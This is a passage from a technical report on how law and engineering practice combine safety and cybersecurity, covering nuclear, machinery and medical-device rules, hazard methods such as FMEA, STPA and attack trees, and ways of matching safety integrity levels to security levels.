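The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its cybersecurity rule for nuclear power plants, 10 CFR 73.54, in 2009 as part of its physical protection regulations. Operators must provide "high assurance" that digital systems performing safety, security or emergency functions are adequately protected against cyberattack. The same requirement covers supporting equipment whose compromise would harm those functions. Each operator must describe how it will provide this protection in a cybersecurity plan, which the NRC must approve.

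Unusually, the rule has operators assume a capable attacker instead of estimating *q*, the likelihood of an attack. The attacker's abilities are set out in the "design basis threat", the government's account of the adversary that a plant must be able to resist. Operators must show that their protections are adequate against that attacker. This makes plants easier to compare, and an operator can't argue that nobody would bother to attack. But the result depends on how well the government has described the attacker, and outsiders can't check this because the details are not public.

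Operators have also objected to the breadth of the rule. In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, petitioned the NRC to narrow it to the equipment that matters most for preventing radiological sabotage. If a plant must protect hundreds of minor devices to a high standard, its specialists have less time for the reactor protection system. But an attacker may reach an important device through a minor one, so the operator needs to do some analysis before leaving any device out.

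The rule, 10 CFR 73.54, may change. An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise its regulations, including its reactor security rules, and to issue final versions by November 2026. Anyone who relies on the rule may want to check its current wording.

In Britain the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) oversees both safety and security, but under different laws. Site licence conditions require operators to produce safety cases, while the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003 require them to follow a security plan that ONR has approved. ONR's *Security Assessment Principles* describe the outcomes that its inspectors look for. One of the main principles covers information and cybersecurity, both for the technology that runs the plant and for office computers.

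In October 2024 a court fined the company that runs Sellafield, the nuclear waste site in north-west England, £332,500 for cybersecurity failings between 2019 and 2023. The company had pleaded guilty to offences that included not arranging required annual checks of its systems. ONR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. Under the security law, the prosecution didn't have to prove that any of them could have caused a release of radiation, because the offence was failing to follow the approved plan. This makes the law easier to enforce, but it also means that the conviction is little evidence of how safe the site was.

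The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't impose either kind of duty, though many countries base their rules on its publications. Its safety requirements for nuclear power plant design call for safety and security measures to be designed together so that neither compromises the other. This addresses problems such as a login screen that delays an operator during an emergency. Showing that an attacker can't defeat a safety function is a separate task, which the IAEA covers mainly in its series on nuclear security.

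The IAEA and IEC 62443 number their security levels in opposite directions, which can confuse people who work in both nuclear and chemical plants. The IAEA's computer security levels run from 1 to 5, and level 1 is the strictest. In IEC 62443, level 1 is the weakest that a purchaser can specify. A purchaser who asks a supplier for "security level 1" without naming the standard could get much weaker or much stricter security than the plant needs.

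### Machinery

On 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation will replace a directive that did not explicitly require machines to resist cyberattacks. The regulation sets health and safety requirements that machines must meet before anyone can sell them in the EU. It applies mainly to manufacturers, but a company that substantially modifies a machine can take on the manufacturer's duties, even if it changes only the software.

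One of these requirements is headed "protection against corruption". For a robot arm that moves car doors, it means that connecting a laptop to the robot, or sending it a message from a remote device, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The robot must also collect evidence when someone changes its software, whether or not that person had permission. A maintenance engineer can then find out that a speed limit has changed, which might otherwise go unnoticed until someone is standing too close to the robot.

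Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". This wording directly links attacks to hazards within safety law, which few of the transport rules do. Manufacturers have to protect only against attacks that are reasonably foreseeable.

People will disagree about what is foreseeable. In *Standardisation and Certification of the 'Internet of Things'*, Leverett, Clayton and Anderson (2017) considered the same word in the law on compensation for injuries and argued that once someone has published a tool for finding a type of software flaw, a manufacturer can hardly claim that such flaws were unforeseeable. If courts and inspectors read the Machinery Regulation this way, the requirement will become stricter as attackers' tools improve, without any change to its text. But the regulation deals mainly with a machine's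 condition when it goes on sale, so an attack that only becomes foreseeable by 2035 may not count against a robot sold in 2027.

The EU's separate Cyber Resilience Act does continue to apply after the sale. It covers most products that connect to a device or a network, from doorbells to industrial controllers, and requires manufacturers to deal with weaknesses during a support period that is normally at least five years. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026. Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, notes that manufacturers must now report vulnerabilities and incidents more thoroughly and quickly. The first warning about a weakness that attackers are already exploiting is due within 24 hours. Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027.

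The two laws overlap without covering the same things:

- A robot that leaks production data but moves safely concerns only the Cyber Resilience Act.
- A press with no data connection falls outside that act, but its maker must still protect the safety software from someone who opens the cabinet.
- A networked robot that an intruder could speed up comes under both.

For most of 2027, a new machine will have to meet the safety requirements on corruption but not yet the main requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act. A manufacturer would be wise to design for both at once, since the machine's controller will probably stay on sale for years.

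Under the Machinery Regulation, authorities must also presume that a machine with a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme meets the requirements on corruption, but only as far as the certificate covers them. For example, a certificate might show that a robot's controller rejects unsigned software, but somebody would still have to show that the robot stops safely when the controller rejects an update halfway through a movement.

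Compensation law is changing at about the same time. Leverett and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the maker of a navigation device could be liable for a defect that hurt someone, while the provider of an online map with the same function could not. They warned that companies would move safety-critical functions into the cloud to escape liability, and recommended extending the law to services. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does much of this by covering software and digital services that a product needs to work. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

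### Medical devices

American law has dealt explicitly with the cybersecurity of new medical devices since March 2023, when section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act took effect. It binds any company that asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A new infusion pump with a network connection would normally qualify. The manufacturer must:

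- submit a plan for finding and dealing with weaknesses after the pump goes on sale, including a way for outsiders to report them;
- have processes that give reasonable assurance that the pump and related systems are "cybersecure", and supply updates; and
- list the software components in the pump, including commercial and open-source ones.

The list would help a manufacturer that faced another flaw like the one in Log4j.

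Section 524B doesn't limit "cybersecure" to protection against weaknesses that could injure a patient, but FDA guidance treats cybersecurity as part of a device's safety. The agency revised this guidance in 2025 to explain section 524B and in 2026 to match new quality management rules. The guidance is not binding, but the FDA is likely to question a manufacturer that ignores it.

In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to assess security risk separately from ordinary safety risk and then connect the two assessments. It separates them because past data can't show how probable an attack is, so manufacturers should estimate how easily someone could exploit a weakness and combine this with the harm that could follow. The FDA also asks for a "multi-patient harm view", a description of how one attack could affect many patients. An ordinary fault in the pump's motor is likely to harm one patient,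 but an attacker who raises the dose limits over the hospital network could affect every patient on a ward.

Before this law, the FDA responded unevenly to attacks. Leverett and colleagues describe how a researcher showed that someone who wanted to change the dose on a Hospira Symbiq infusion pump could reach the pump over Wi-Fi. The FDA acted against the pump a year later, in 2015. Leverett and colleagues say the agency ordered hospitals to stop using it, but the FDA's notice "strongly encouraged" them to do so. They also say that researchers had found similar problems in at least 300 other devices and that the FDA was unwilling to investigate how many more were vulnerable.

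They contrast this with how the agency treated confusing controls. On some versions of one pump, the keys for raising and lowering the dose were 2 and 0, while on others with the same model number they were 5 and 0. Leverett and colleagues knew of no infusion pump that the FDA had recalled because it was hard to use, even though such problems killed patients and no cyberattack was known to have killed anyone in a hospital. Their comparison is a warning for safety regulators that take on security, because a hacker's dramatic demonstration can attract more attention than a dull fault that does more harm.

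Section 524B makes manufacturers responsible for making new devices secure. Manufacturers used to say that hospitals should block attacks at the edge of their networks, while hospitals said that manufacturers should make devices that resist attack. The law doesn't apply to a pump already on the ward unless its maker seeks a new authorisation, for example for a significant change, and the hospital still has to run its own network. The FDA relies mainly on documents that the manufacturer submits. Leverett and colleagues criticised it for this in 2017, because reviewing a document is a weak substitute for trying to break into the pump.

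The EU's Cyber Resilience Act leaves out medical devices because they have their own law. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to take information security into account when they develop software, and to specify the security measures the device needs to run as intended. A hospital that buys a pump should ask for that specification, since the manufacturer's safety argument may depend on a firewall that the hospital doesn't have.

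### Three ways to write the law

Lawmakers can make security part of the general duty to be safe, create a separate duty to be secure, or create a security duty that applies only where safety is at stake. Part-IS in European aviation is the clearest example of the third approach. Most of the rules for industry and medicine take one of the first two approaches or mix them.

| Rule | Who must comply | Legal design | Position in December 2026 |
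|---|---|---|---|
| COMAH (Britain) | Operators of major-hazard sites | Inside the safety duty | In force; benchmark moving from OG86 to IEC 62443 |
| NIS Regulations (Britain) | The most critical operators | Separate | In force; amending bill before Parliament in October |
| 10 CFR 73.54 (US) | Nuclear power plants | Security rule, mostly limited to safety and emergency functions | Adopted in 2009; subject to a wider revision |
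| Nuclear Industries Security Regulations (Britain) | Nuclear operators | Separate | In force |
| Machinery Regulation (EU) | Manufacturers | Inside the safety duty | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of connected products | Separate | Reporting since September 2026; most duties from December 2027 |
| Section 524B (US) | Applicants for new medical devices | Security rule inside a safety law | In force since March 2023 |

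The great advantage of making security part of the safety duty is that someone must work out how an attack could lead to a hazard. An operator can't show that it has taken all measures necessary to prevent a major accident if it ignores cyberattacks that could cause one. The duty also covers new kinds of attack without being amended. But it is vague, which is why HSE needed OG86. Without a benchmark, the result depends on how much the inspector knows about computers.

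A separate regime can employ specialists and set definite tasks, such as Sellafield's annual checks. It can also protect things that matter for reasons other than safety, such as the electricity supply. But it can produce odd incentives when the security regulator doesn't consider the whole system. Leverett and colleagues give an example from the American electricity grid. The rules required security controls for critical equipment, which included any power station able to start up while the grid was down. Operators couldn't pass the cost on to customers, so some plant managers removed the diesel generators that gave their stations this ability, to escape the rules. This made the grid harder to restart after any failure, accidental or not.

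A separate security law can also lapse while the hazard it addresses remains. The American programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists, whose requirements included cybersecurity, lost its legal authority in July 2023 when Congress failed to renew it. By contrast, British chemical companies would still have to prevent major accidents even if Parliament repealed every cybersecurity law.

Limiting a security regime to safety effects avoids spending effort on systems that can't affect safety, such as a canteen website. But someone has to decide what could affect safety before doing the detailed analysis that would reveal it. If an airline wrongly decides that a planning tool is harmless, the regime won't cover that tool. UN Regulation 155 on cars covers every kind of cyber threat, so it also requires work on threats that don't affect safety.

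The best starting point for a safety case is a legal safety duty that includes security, because the law then requires the safety argument to cover attackers. A separate security regime can supply evidence for that argument, but this evidence isn't enough by itself, because a certificate for a controller doesn't show what happens to the robot it controls.

In *Regulating Cyberworthiness*, Van Zomeren, Deane and colleagues (2025) searched for key terms in the regulations and guidance of maritime, aviation and nuclear regulators in the United States, the EU and Australia. They concluded that most of these documents treat cyber matters and physical safety separately, and are generally based on the assumption that ordinary cybersecurity is enough to make the digital parts of a system safe. They propose that regulators instead assess "cyberworthiness", which is roughly whether a system can keep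 delivering its physical outputs safely in a hostile digital environment.

The study's main criticism applies to several of these rules, especially the nuclear ones, which put most cybersecurity duties under security law. But counting words can miss a duty that never mentions computers, such as COMAH's general duty to prevent major accidents, which HSE uses to inspect cybersecurity. The study also didn't examine machinery or medical devices, where lawmakers have linked cybersecurity to safety more explicitly. "Cyberworthiness" is a reasonable name for the goal, but a company that already has a good safety case covering cyberattacks would gain little from a second document under that name.

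Whichever design lawmakers choose, the regulator needs staff who can judge the answers it gets. The European Commission asked Leverett and colleagues whether Europe needed one powerful cybersecurity regulator or some expertise in each sector. They argued that much of the work is specific to each industry and that safety regulators need their own security expertise, partly because security agencies have other priorities. When Britain planned to put a remote off switch in every home's electricity meter, its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, helped redesign the security. The protections it approved focused on an enemy who might shut down the grid and did little to address fraud against individual customers. Similarly, an agency concerned with attacks on the whole country may not spend much time on one hospital's pumps.

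Van Zomeren and colleagues favour rules that set goals and let companies choose the methods, because technology changes too fast for detailed instructions. They acknowledge that this makes the regulator's job harder. An inspector has to understand both the attack and the plant to judge whether the attack could defeat a shutdown system. The British energy department reports a significant shortage of professionals who combine cyber and engineering skills, so regulators have to compete for them with the companies they inspect.

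## Analysing hazards and attacks together

Judging whether an attack could defeat a shutdown system requires working out how the attack would happen. Most safety engineers would start by breaking the system into parts and asking how each could fail. The *STPA Handbook*, the manual for a newer method, says people have dealt with complexity this way for centuries. This approach works well for parts that wear out, but an ordinary hazard study, like a failure-rate calculation, assumes that faults are accidental and independent.

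*SAFE and Secure* (Procter, Vasserman and Hatcliff, 2017) says that safety analysts have concentrated for decades on natural or accidental causes. An analyst who looks only for things that break won't list a valve that opens on an intruder's command.

Safety engineers look for common causes of failure, such as a fire that burns through two cables, but they have less practice at treating a stolen password as a common cause. Slides from Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan (2019) quote the MIT professor Stuart Madnick as saying that "all engineers are trained wrong" because they learn to treat events as independent. That is too harsh, but some methods cover only one failure at a time, and so miss attacks that combine several.

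Leveson (2026) writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and that their assumptions about what causes accidents are no longer complete. Leveson developed the best-known alternative and so isn't a neutral critic, but the criticism of those assumptions clearly holds for attacks.

### The CAA's sequence, applied to a valve

CAP 3254, the CAA's guidance on cloud computing, recommends three analyses. A functional hazard assessment identifies what must not go wrong. A failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) examines how parts could fail. A system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) then examines how commands could become unsafe even when no part has failed. The CAA wrote the guidance for aircraft and spacecraft, but the sequence also suits the petrol tank.

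Suppose the company now lets dispatchers in a distant control room send an "open valve" command to the tank's inlet valve. The safety system still shuts the valve if the level rises too far. But a faulty sensor sometimes shuts it for no reason while a delivery is waiting, so dispatchers can also override the safety system remotely for half an hour. The pump delivers 10 cubic metres a minute, and the level at which the safety system acts leaves 60 cubic metres of free space. (These details and figures are invented.)

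In a **functional hazard assessment**, the analyst asks what would happen if each function stopped, ran late or acted on corrupt data. If the valve's "open" function stops working, deliveries are delayed. If the valve opens at the wrong time, petrol may flow into a full tank, spill and catch fire, so this is the hazard to prevent. With the pump running, the tank overflows six minutes after the level passes the limit. Any protection has to work within that time, so it can't rely on a technician who lives 20 minutes away.

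The assessment produces a list of functions for the next stage, ranked by the severity of their failure, with limits on delay and on the age of data. The CAA also expects analysts to start linking security events to safety outcomes at this stage. In the tank example, they would note that an outsider with a stolen password could gain control of the valve, though they would not yet know how.

**Failure modes and effects analysis.** The analyst now lists the parts, including digital ones such as the login service and the queue that holds messages until the site can receive them. Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018), in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering*, describe the usual scoring. Each failure gets a number, normally from 1 to 10, for its severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, and the product of the three ranks it. For the tank, part of the table might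 be:

| Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor sticks at a low reading | Safety system leaves the valve open | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |
| Queue delivers an "open" command late | Valve opens on a tank that has since been filled | 7 | 4 | 5 | 140 |
| Valve jams open | Petrol keeps flowing | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Login certificate expires | Dispatcher can't open the valve | 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 |

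These scores help a maintenance manager but can mislead a security engineer because, as Nigam and colleagues warn, the occurrence score reflects the likelihood of a fault, not of an attack. The other two scores remain useful, since an attacker might well look for a severe failure that nobody would notice.

The worst failures go on to the third analysis. However, the table has no row for a valve that opens on a proper command, because nothing has failed.

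**System-theoretic process analysis.** STPA treats accidents as a problem of control instead of a problem of failure, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains. The analyst draws the system as a hierarchy in which commands go down and feedback comes back up. Here, the dispatcher sends commands to a controller at the site, the controller moves the valve, and the level reading returns to the dispatcher. For each command, the analyst considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

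- Nobody gives the command. For "open", this only delays a delivery.
- Somebody gives it when they shouldn't, such as when the tank is full.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long, so that the valve is still open when the level passes the limit.

The analyst then looks for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe command. Suppose the network goes down just as a dispatcher sends "open". The dispatcher phones the site, where a worker opens the valve by hand, fills the tank and shuts the valve. When the network recovers, the queue delivers the old message and the valve opens again. The queue, the controller and the valve all worked as designed. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) gives such unsafe interactions between correctly functioning components as the reason for using STPA.

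STPA-Sec extends STPA to cover deliberate causes. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) credits it to Young and Leveson. In one scenario, an intruder has stolen a dispatcher's password and waits for a delivery. When the safety system shuts the valve, the intruder overrides it and commands the valve to open. Petrol spills six minutes later, again without any part failing.

The intruder's command would also pass the CAA's test for remote commands, which covers only the message and its sender. The design therefore has to check the state of the tank too. The analysis might produce two constraints:

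1. Nobody can override the safety system over the network. An override requires a key switch at the tank.
2. The site controller opens the valve only if the command is less than two minutes old and a local sensor shows room for the delivery.

The first constraint stops the intruder, and the second deals with the delayed message. The CAA wants engineers to turn such constraints into design requirements or automatic checks, then record them as mitigations in the two earlier analyses. Engineers then have to examine the mitigations too. For instance, the key switch needs its own row in the FMEA because someone may leave it in the override position, much as staff at the Saudi plant left theirs in the position that allowed changes.

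### What the security team contributes

A safety analyst may not know how easy it is to steal a dispatcher's password, so the second edition of CAP 3254 includes an annex on using a company's existing security risk assessment. The annex calls for information such as credible attack paths, weaknesses in login services and the results of security tests, but only where these could affect safety. It doesn't require a particular security method, and it too warns against relying on a security certificate alone.

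Safety findings should also reach the security team. The dispatcher's account may look like any other office login to that team. Once the safety analysis shows that the account can override the safety system, the team has a reason to protect the account better, or to support removing its ability to override.

The security team still needs its own analysis alongside STPA-Sec. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) notes that STPA-Sec identifies only security goals related to safety and gives little guidance on security concepts. The focus on safety-related goals is mostly an advantage for a safety case.

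### Attack trees and the methods used for cars

A fault tree starts from an undesired event and works down to its causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that one is enough. An attack tree has the same structure, but breaks down an attacker's goal into steps. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 14 ways of modelling safety and security together and found that half of them combined these two kinds of tree. The simplest way to combine them is to attach an attack tree to each basic fault in the fault tree, showing how someone could cause that fault.

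For the tank to overflow, the valve must be open when it shouldn't be AND the safety system must fail to shut it. Suppose accidental faults cause the first in 1 of 100 deliveries and the second in 1 of 1,000 cases. If they are independent, both happen in 1 of 100,000 deliveries. But in the original design, an intruder with the dispatcher's password can open the valve and override the safety system, so one theft defeats both barriers. A joint tree is good at revealing this, provided the analyst thinks to put the password under both branches.

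Calculating with joint trees is harder, because OR gates work differently in fault trees and attack trees. Suppose an intruder could get in through a fraudulent email with probability 0.2, or through a supplier's remote link with probability 0.1. A fault tree combines these as independent causes, giving 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.28. As Kolb and colleagues explain, an attack tree uses the higher value, 0.2, which makes sense if the attacker tries only the best route. An analyst who joins the trees has to decide which rule applies, and will have to guess the probabilities of the attack steps in either case.

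Even without numbers, the trees can save the security team some work. Nigam and colleagues suggest that penetration testers start from the smallest combinations of faults that cause the undesired event, instead of having to find those combinations themselves.

Car makers usually run two analyses side by side. The first, a hazard analysis and risk assessment, rates how badly a malfunction could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm, and whether the driver could keep control. The second, a threat analysis, rates the impact of an attack and how feasible it is. The severity rating from the hazard analysis can be used as the safety part of the impact rating in the threat analysis. The SAHARA method combines the hazard analysis with STRIDE, a checklist of threats that includes spoofing and tampering.

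The ratings of how often a situation arises and whether a driver could cope are harder to apply to attacks. A steering fault that matters only on a wet mountain road may get a low rating because few drivers are on such a road at any moment. But an attacker who can see the car's position could wait until it is on one before causing the fault.

### When safety and security conflict

Kolb and colleagues use a locked door as their running example. If it is locked, people can't escape from a fire, and if it is unlocked, a burglar can walk in. Nigam and colleagues write a version of this problem as two rules:

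- If there is a fire, the door is unlocked.
- If nobody has shown valid identification, the door is locked.

The rules contradict each other when there is a fire and nobody has shown identification. Nigam and colleagues show how software can find such conflicts in a long list of requirements. It looks for requirements that refer to the same signal, in this case the door lock, then checks whether they would require opposite values for that signal in any situation. Nigam and colleagues resolve this conflict by locking the door only if there is no valid identification and no fire.

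The new rule is consistent, but it lets an intruder unlock the door by setting off the fire alarm. A push bar that opens the door only from the inside would be better for most buildings. The model doesn't distinguish between the two sides of the door, so the software could never suggest it. People who know the building still have to resolve the contradictions that the software finds.

A screen that locks itself presents a similar problem. Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues point out in *Secure-by-design through Integrated Security, Safety and Human Factors* that strong authentication can delay urgent safety actions. The solution is fairly easy for the petrol tank, because shutting the valve is safe. Anyone at the site could press a button to shut it, but opening it, which may be unsafe, would require a login. An infusion pump is harder, because stopping the drug can also hurt the patient. The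 pump might let a nurse change the rate in an emergency without a password, but sound an alert and record the change so that a colleague checks it soon afterwards.

Security checks can also delay a safety message. Suppose a plant must shut a valve within 500 milliseconds of detecting high pressure, and the sensor, controller and valve take 450. A filter that inspects every message adds 20 milliseconds on average but 100 when traffic is heavy, which would make the valve shut too late. An attacker may be able to create heavy traffic deliberately. The engineers could allow time for security checks from the beginning, or send the safety message over a separate wire. They also have to decide what happens if the filter breaks, since blocking all messages would prevent the shutdown and allowing them all would let an attacker's messages through.

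Safety and security measures sometimes help each other. Nigam and colleagues give the example of a code that detects tampering with a message. The code also detects accidental corruption, so engineers can drop the older check they used for that.

A security fix can create a safety problem, and vice versa, so Nigam and colleagues propose passing the analysis back and forth between safety and security engineers until the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, an attacker might set off an airbag by sending it a false signal, so the security engineer adds a check that the signal is plausible. The safety engineer must then show that this check won't stop the airbag from working in a real crash. Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, proposes keeping the two disciplines separate but having them exchange information at agreed points.

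The British rail code's advice to record each conflict, the decision and the reason is useful here too. Without that record, an engineer who joins the project years later may remove the push bar or the separate wire as an unnecessary expense.

### The defence laboratory's trial

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) paid a team from Bournemouth University and the consultancy Mima to try an approach that also included human factors, the study of how people interact with systems. *Managing tensions between security, safety and human factors requirements analyses* (2025) reports the results. The team extended CAIRIS, an open-source program that links security requirements to the reasons for them, so that it could also record hazards, unsafe commands, the steps of a person's task, and influences on performance such as fatigue.

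Dstl then gave the team a case study about a planned drone, Pandora, that would deliver ammunition, batteries and medicine to troops. The troops would track deliveries with a plugin on ordinary mobile devices. Dstl named three unacceptable losses: death or injury, loss of a drone, and disclosure of information about ammunition deliveries. The team had a month to write the plugin's requirements but spent only about a week on them. Its document contained 10 key user requirements, 16 other user requirements, 23 for human factors and safety, and 8 for security.

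Dstl compared the document with points it had written in advance. The requirements covered all the points on organisation, 69% of those on equipment, between 50% and 56% of those on training, personnel, information and logistics, and none of those on military concepts and doctrine. Dstl thought more access to defence expertise, better time management and better quality checks would have improved these figures considerably.

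It made five recommendations, most of them prompted by something that went wrong:

1. Pass on requirements that fall outside the project. The team asked for the drone to detect false GPS signals, which is sensible but isn't the plugin's job.
2. When engineers write down a solution, use it to start a conversation about the need behind it. One requirement named a specific encryption standard before anyone had decided how the devices would communicate.
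3. Keep the links between requirements and analyses consistent in the software and the documents. One engineer couldn't use the program, so some of the links in the final document were wrong.
4. State what skills the work requires. Human factors and security specialists sometimes understood the word "risk" differently.
5. Build routine quality checks into the tools and the process, because a mistake in one step affects all the later ones.

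This is sound advice, and Dstl was unusually open about the failures. Thron and colleagues, who include members of the supplier's team, are more positive. They report that important requirements emerged where the disciplines met, such as when a security control increased an operator's workload during an urgent task. They say some of these requirements would not have been evident without the extra analyses. That is plausible, but nobody tested it by giving the same case to separate safety and security teams. They also say the process made late redesign less likely, but the trial ended with a requirements document, so it can't show this. The rules also prohibited collecting data from human participants, so the human factors analysis didn't include watching anyone use such a device.

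### How little anyone has compared the methods

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) is the most careful comparison among these studies, though it didn't involve attacks. In it, 21 students analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. They worked in three groups of seven, and each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, each on a different system.

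| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA took the longest but still produced about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA. The first column adds up to 100%, so it shows each method's share of the requirements the students produced, not the share of the necessary requirements that each method found. A long list may include trivial items, and all three methods could have missed the same serious hazard. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and experts might get different results.

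Studies that include attacks are smaller still. Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, applied three joint methods to one boat and concluded that the strength of STPA with STPA-Sec was its focus on how safety and security interact. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen later studied an autonomous boat in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* and found more safety risks when they did the security analysis first. If that holds generally, it is a reason to bring the security team in earlier than the CAA's third step. But one case study can't establish the best order for a refinery or an aircraft.

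*A comparative study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E method* compares these two newer methods on a conceptual autonomous ship and says that only a few empirical studies have attempted such comparisons. Kolb and colleagues found no large case studies for any of the 14 approaches they reviewed. The biggest tree they list had 24 gates, while a real plant may have thousands of parts. They also found that none of the approaches introduced a new way to measure how safety and security affect each other.

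None of these studies checked an analysis against attacks that happened later, which would be the most convincing test. A cheaper test would be to have several teams analyse the same test plant, each with a different method, and then have skilled attackers try to compromise it. Until someone runs such a test, a duty holder can reasonably choose a method because its staff understand it or its regulator recommends it, but can't claim that research has shown that the method finds the most attacks.

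## Deciding how much security is enough

After finding the ways someone could attack a petrol tank, engineers still have to decide how difficult to make those attacks. They could always add another security measure, so they need a reason to stop. For accidental faults, they have one, because they can calculate how often the safety functions are likely to fail and compare the result with a target.

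That calculation needs a fairly steady failure rate, but attackers choose when to attack. Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, notes that the risk can change at once when a new weakness becomes known, even though the software has not changed. *The Notion of Security Risk* therefore replaces "probability" with "chances of harm" for attacks, and grades those chances by who knows about the weakness, starting with a weakness that nobody has noticed.

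In *Cyber Security and the UK's current regulatory approach*, a set of slides from HSE, Lea says that the risk from a process fault depends on likelihood and consequence, while the risk from an attack depends on the threat, the vulnerability, the attractiveness of the target, the attacker's capability and the consequence. Several of these are facts about the attacker, which testing at the plant will not reveal.

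### Integrity levels and security levels

Safety integrity levels and security levels both run from 1 to 4, and it is tempting to read across the rows:

| Level | SIL: chance that the safety function fails when needed | SL: what the system should resist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | Deliberate attack by simple means, with few resources, general skills and low motivation |
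| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Sophisticated attack, with moderate resources, knowledge of control systems and moderate motivation |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Sophisticated attack, with extended resources, knowledge of control systems and high motivation |

These SIL ranges are for functions that seldom have to act, such as the tank's shutdown. For functions that act often or continuously, IEC 61508 sets the ranges in dangerous failures per hour instead. The range is 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ at SIL 1 and falls to 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ at SIL 4.

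The SIL number is based only on hardware reliability, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Code of Practice Cyber Security and Safety* (2020), written with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. For software, engineers follow the development methods that the standard prescribes for each level, and the standard then treats the software as good enough. Ladkin's message to a safety engineers' mailing list, *IEC TR 63069* (2019), makes the same distinction between random failures, which have numerical criteria, and design faults, which don't. Attackers mostly exploit design faults, which the SIL number doesn't measure.

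A security level isn't really a single number either. IEC 62443 has seven groups of requirements:

- identifying users
- controlling what they may do
- system integrity
- confidentiality
- restricting data flow
- responding to events
- availability

Each group can have its own level, which gives 4⁷ = 16,384 possible combinations (Braband, 2016, *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*). The standard also distinguishes the level a company is aiming for, the level its equipment could reach and the level it has achieved. A controller capable of SL 3 may achieve much less if nobody changes the default password. Even with a well-chosen target, engineers still have to select the rules that control traffic between parts of a network, because the level doesn't determine them by itself (*A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology*, 2026).

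Some practitioners still compare SLs with SILs. Documentation from PLCnext, an industrial control platform, suggests that an SL "could be compared" to a SIL, but also calls the SL a qualitative measure. Ladkin (2016), in *Rethinking Safety and Security/11 PCB Layout Myths*, calls equating different kinds of level a common mistake and describes a SIL as a reliability requirement on a safety function. Braband also finds no simple match between SLs and SILs.

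In 2015 a draft of IEC 62443-3-2 tried to derive security levels much as safety engineers derive a SIL, from the risk reduction needed. It scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplied them to get a risk *R*, took 4 as tolerable and set

SL = the whole-number part of (*R*/4 − 1/4), up to a maximum of 4.

A "likely" attack with "major" impact scores 4 × 4 = 16 and needs SL 3. A "remote" attack with "critical" impact scores 1 × 5 = 5 and needs SL 1. The draft failed its vote. Braband objects that nobody had justified the tolerable score, and that the numbers only rank the categories, so multiplying them is meaningless. The formula also gives the "remote" but "critical" case protection against casual misuse, even if only professionals would attempt that attack.

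Kosmowski, Śliwiński and Piesik (2019), in *Integrated Functional Safety and Cybersecurity*, use security to cap the safety level that can be claimed for a system, rather than converting one scale into the other. Their example is a machine that treats cord for tyres, with a guard door that unlocks only after the machine has stopped. The components' failure data gave 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, enough for "e", the best of the five performance levels used for machinery. The seven security levels (3, 2, 3, 2, 2, 3 and 2) averaged 2.43, which capped the claim at "d", the level the door needed.

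The cap makes sense, since weak security does undermine a reliability claim, but the averaging is hard to defend. If the company improved confidentiality from 2 to 3, the average would rise to 2.57 and the door would qualify for an "e", although keeping its signals secret doesn't help it stay locked. Experts can give confidentiality a lower weight, but then the result depends on the weights they choose. The method also allows a higher claim for systems with backup hardware. A backup helps when a part breaks, but an intruder who can reprogram one controller can often reprogram the backup too.

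Security equipment can need its own SIL because its failure can affect safety. For example, a broken message filter can block a shutdown, so the safety calculation should include the filter's reliability. But that reliability doesn't indicate how well the filter keeps intruders out.

### A furnace: illustrative calculation

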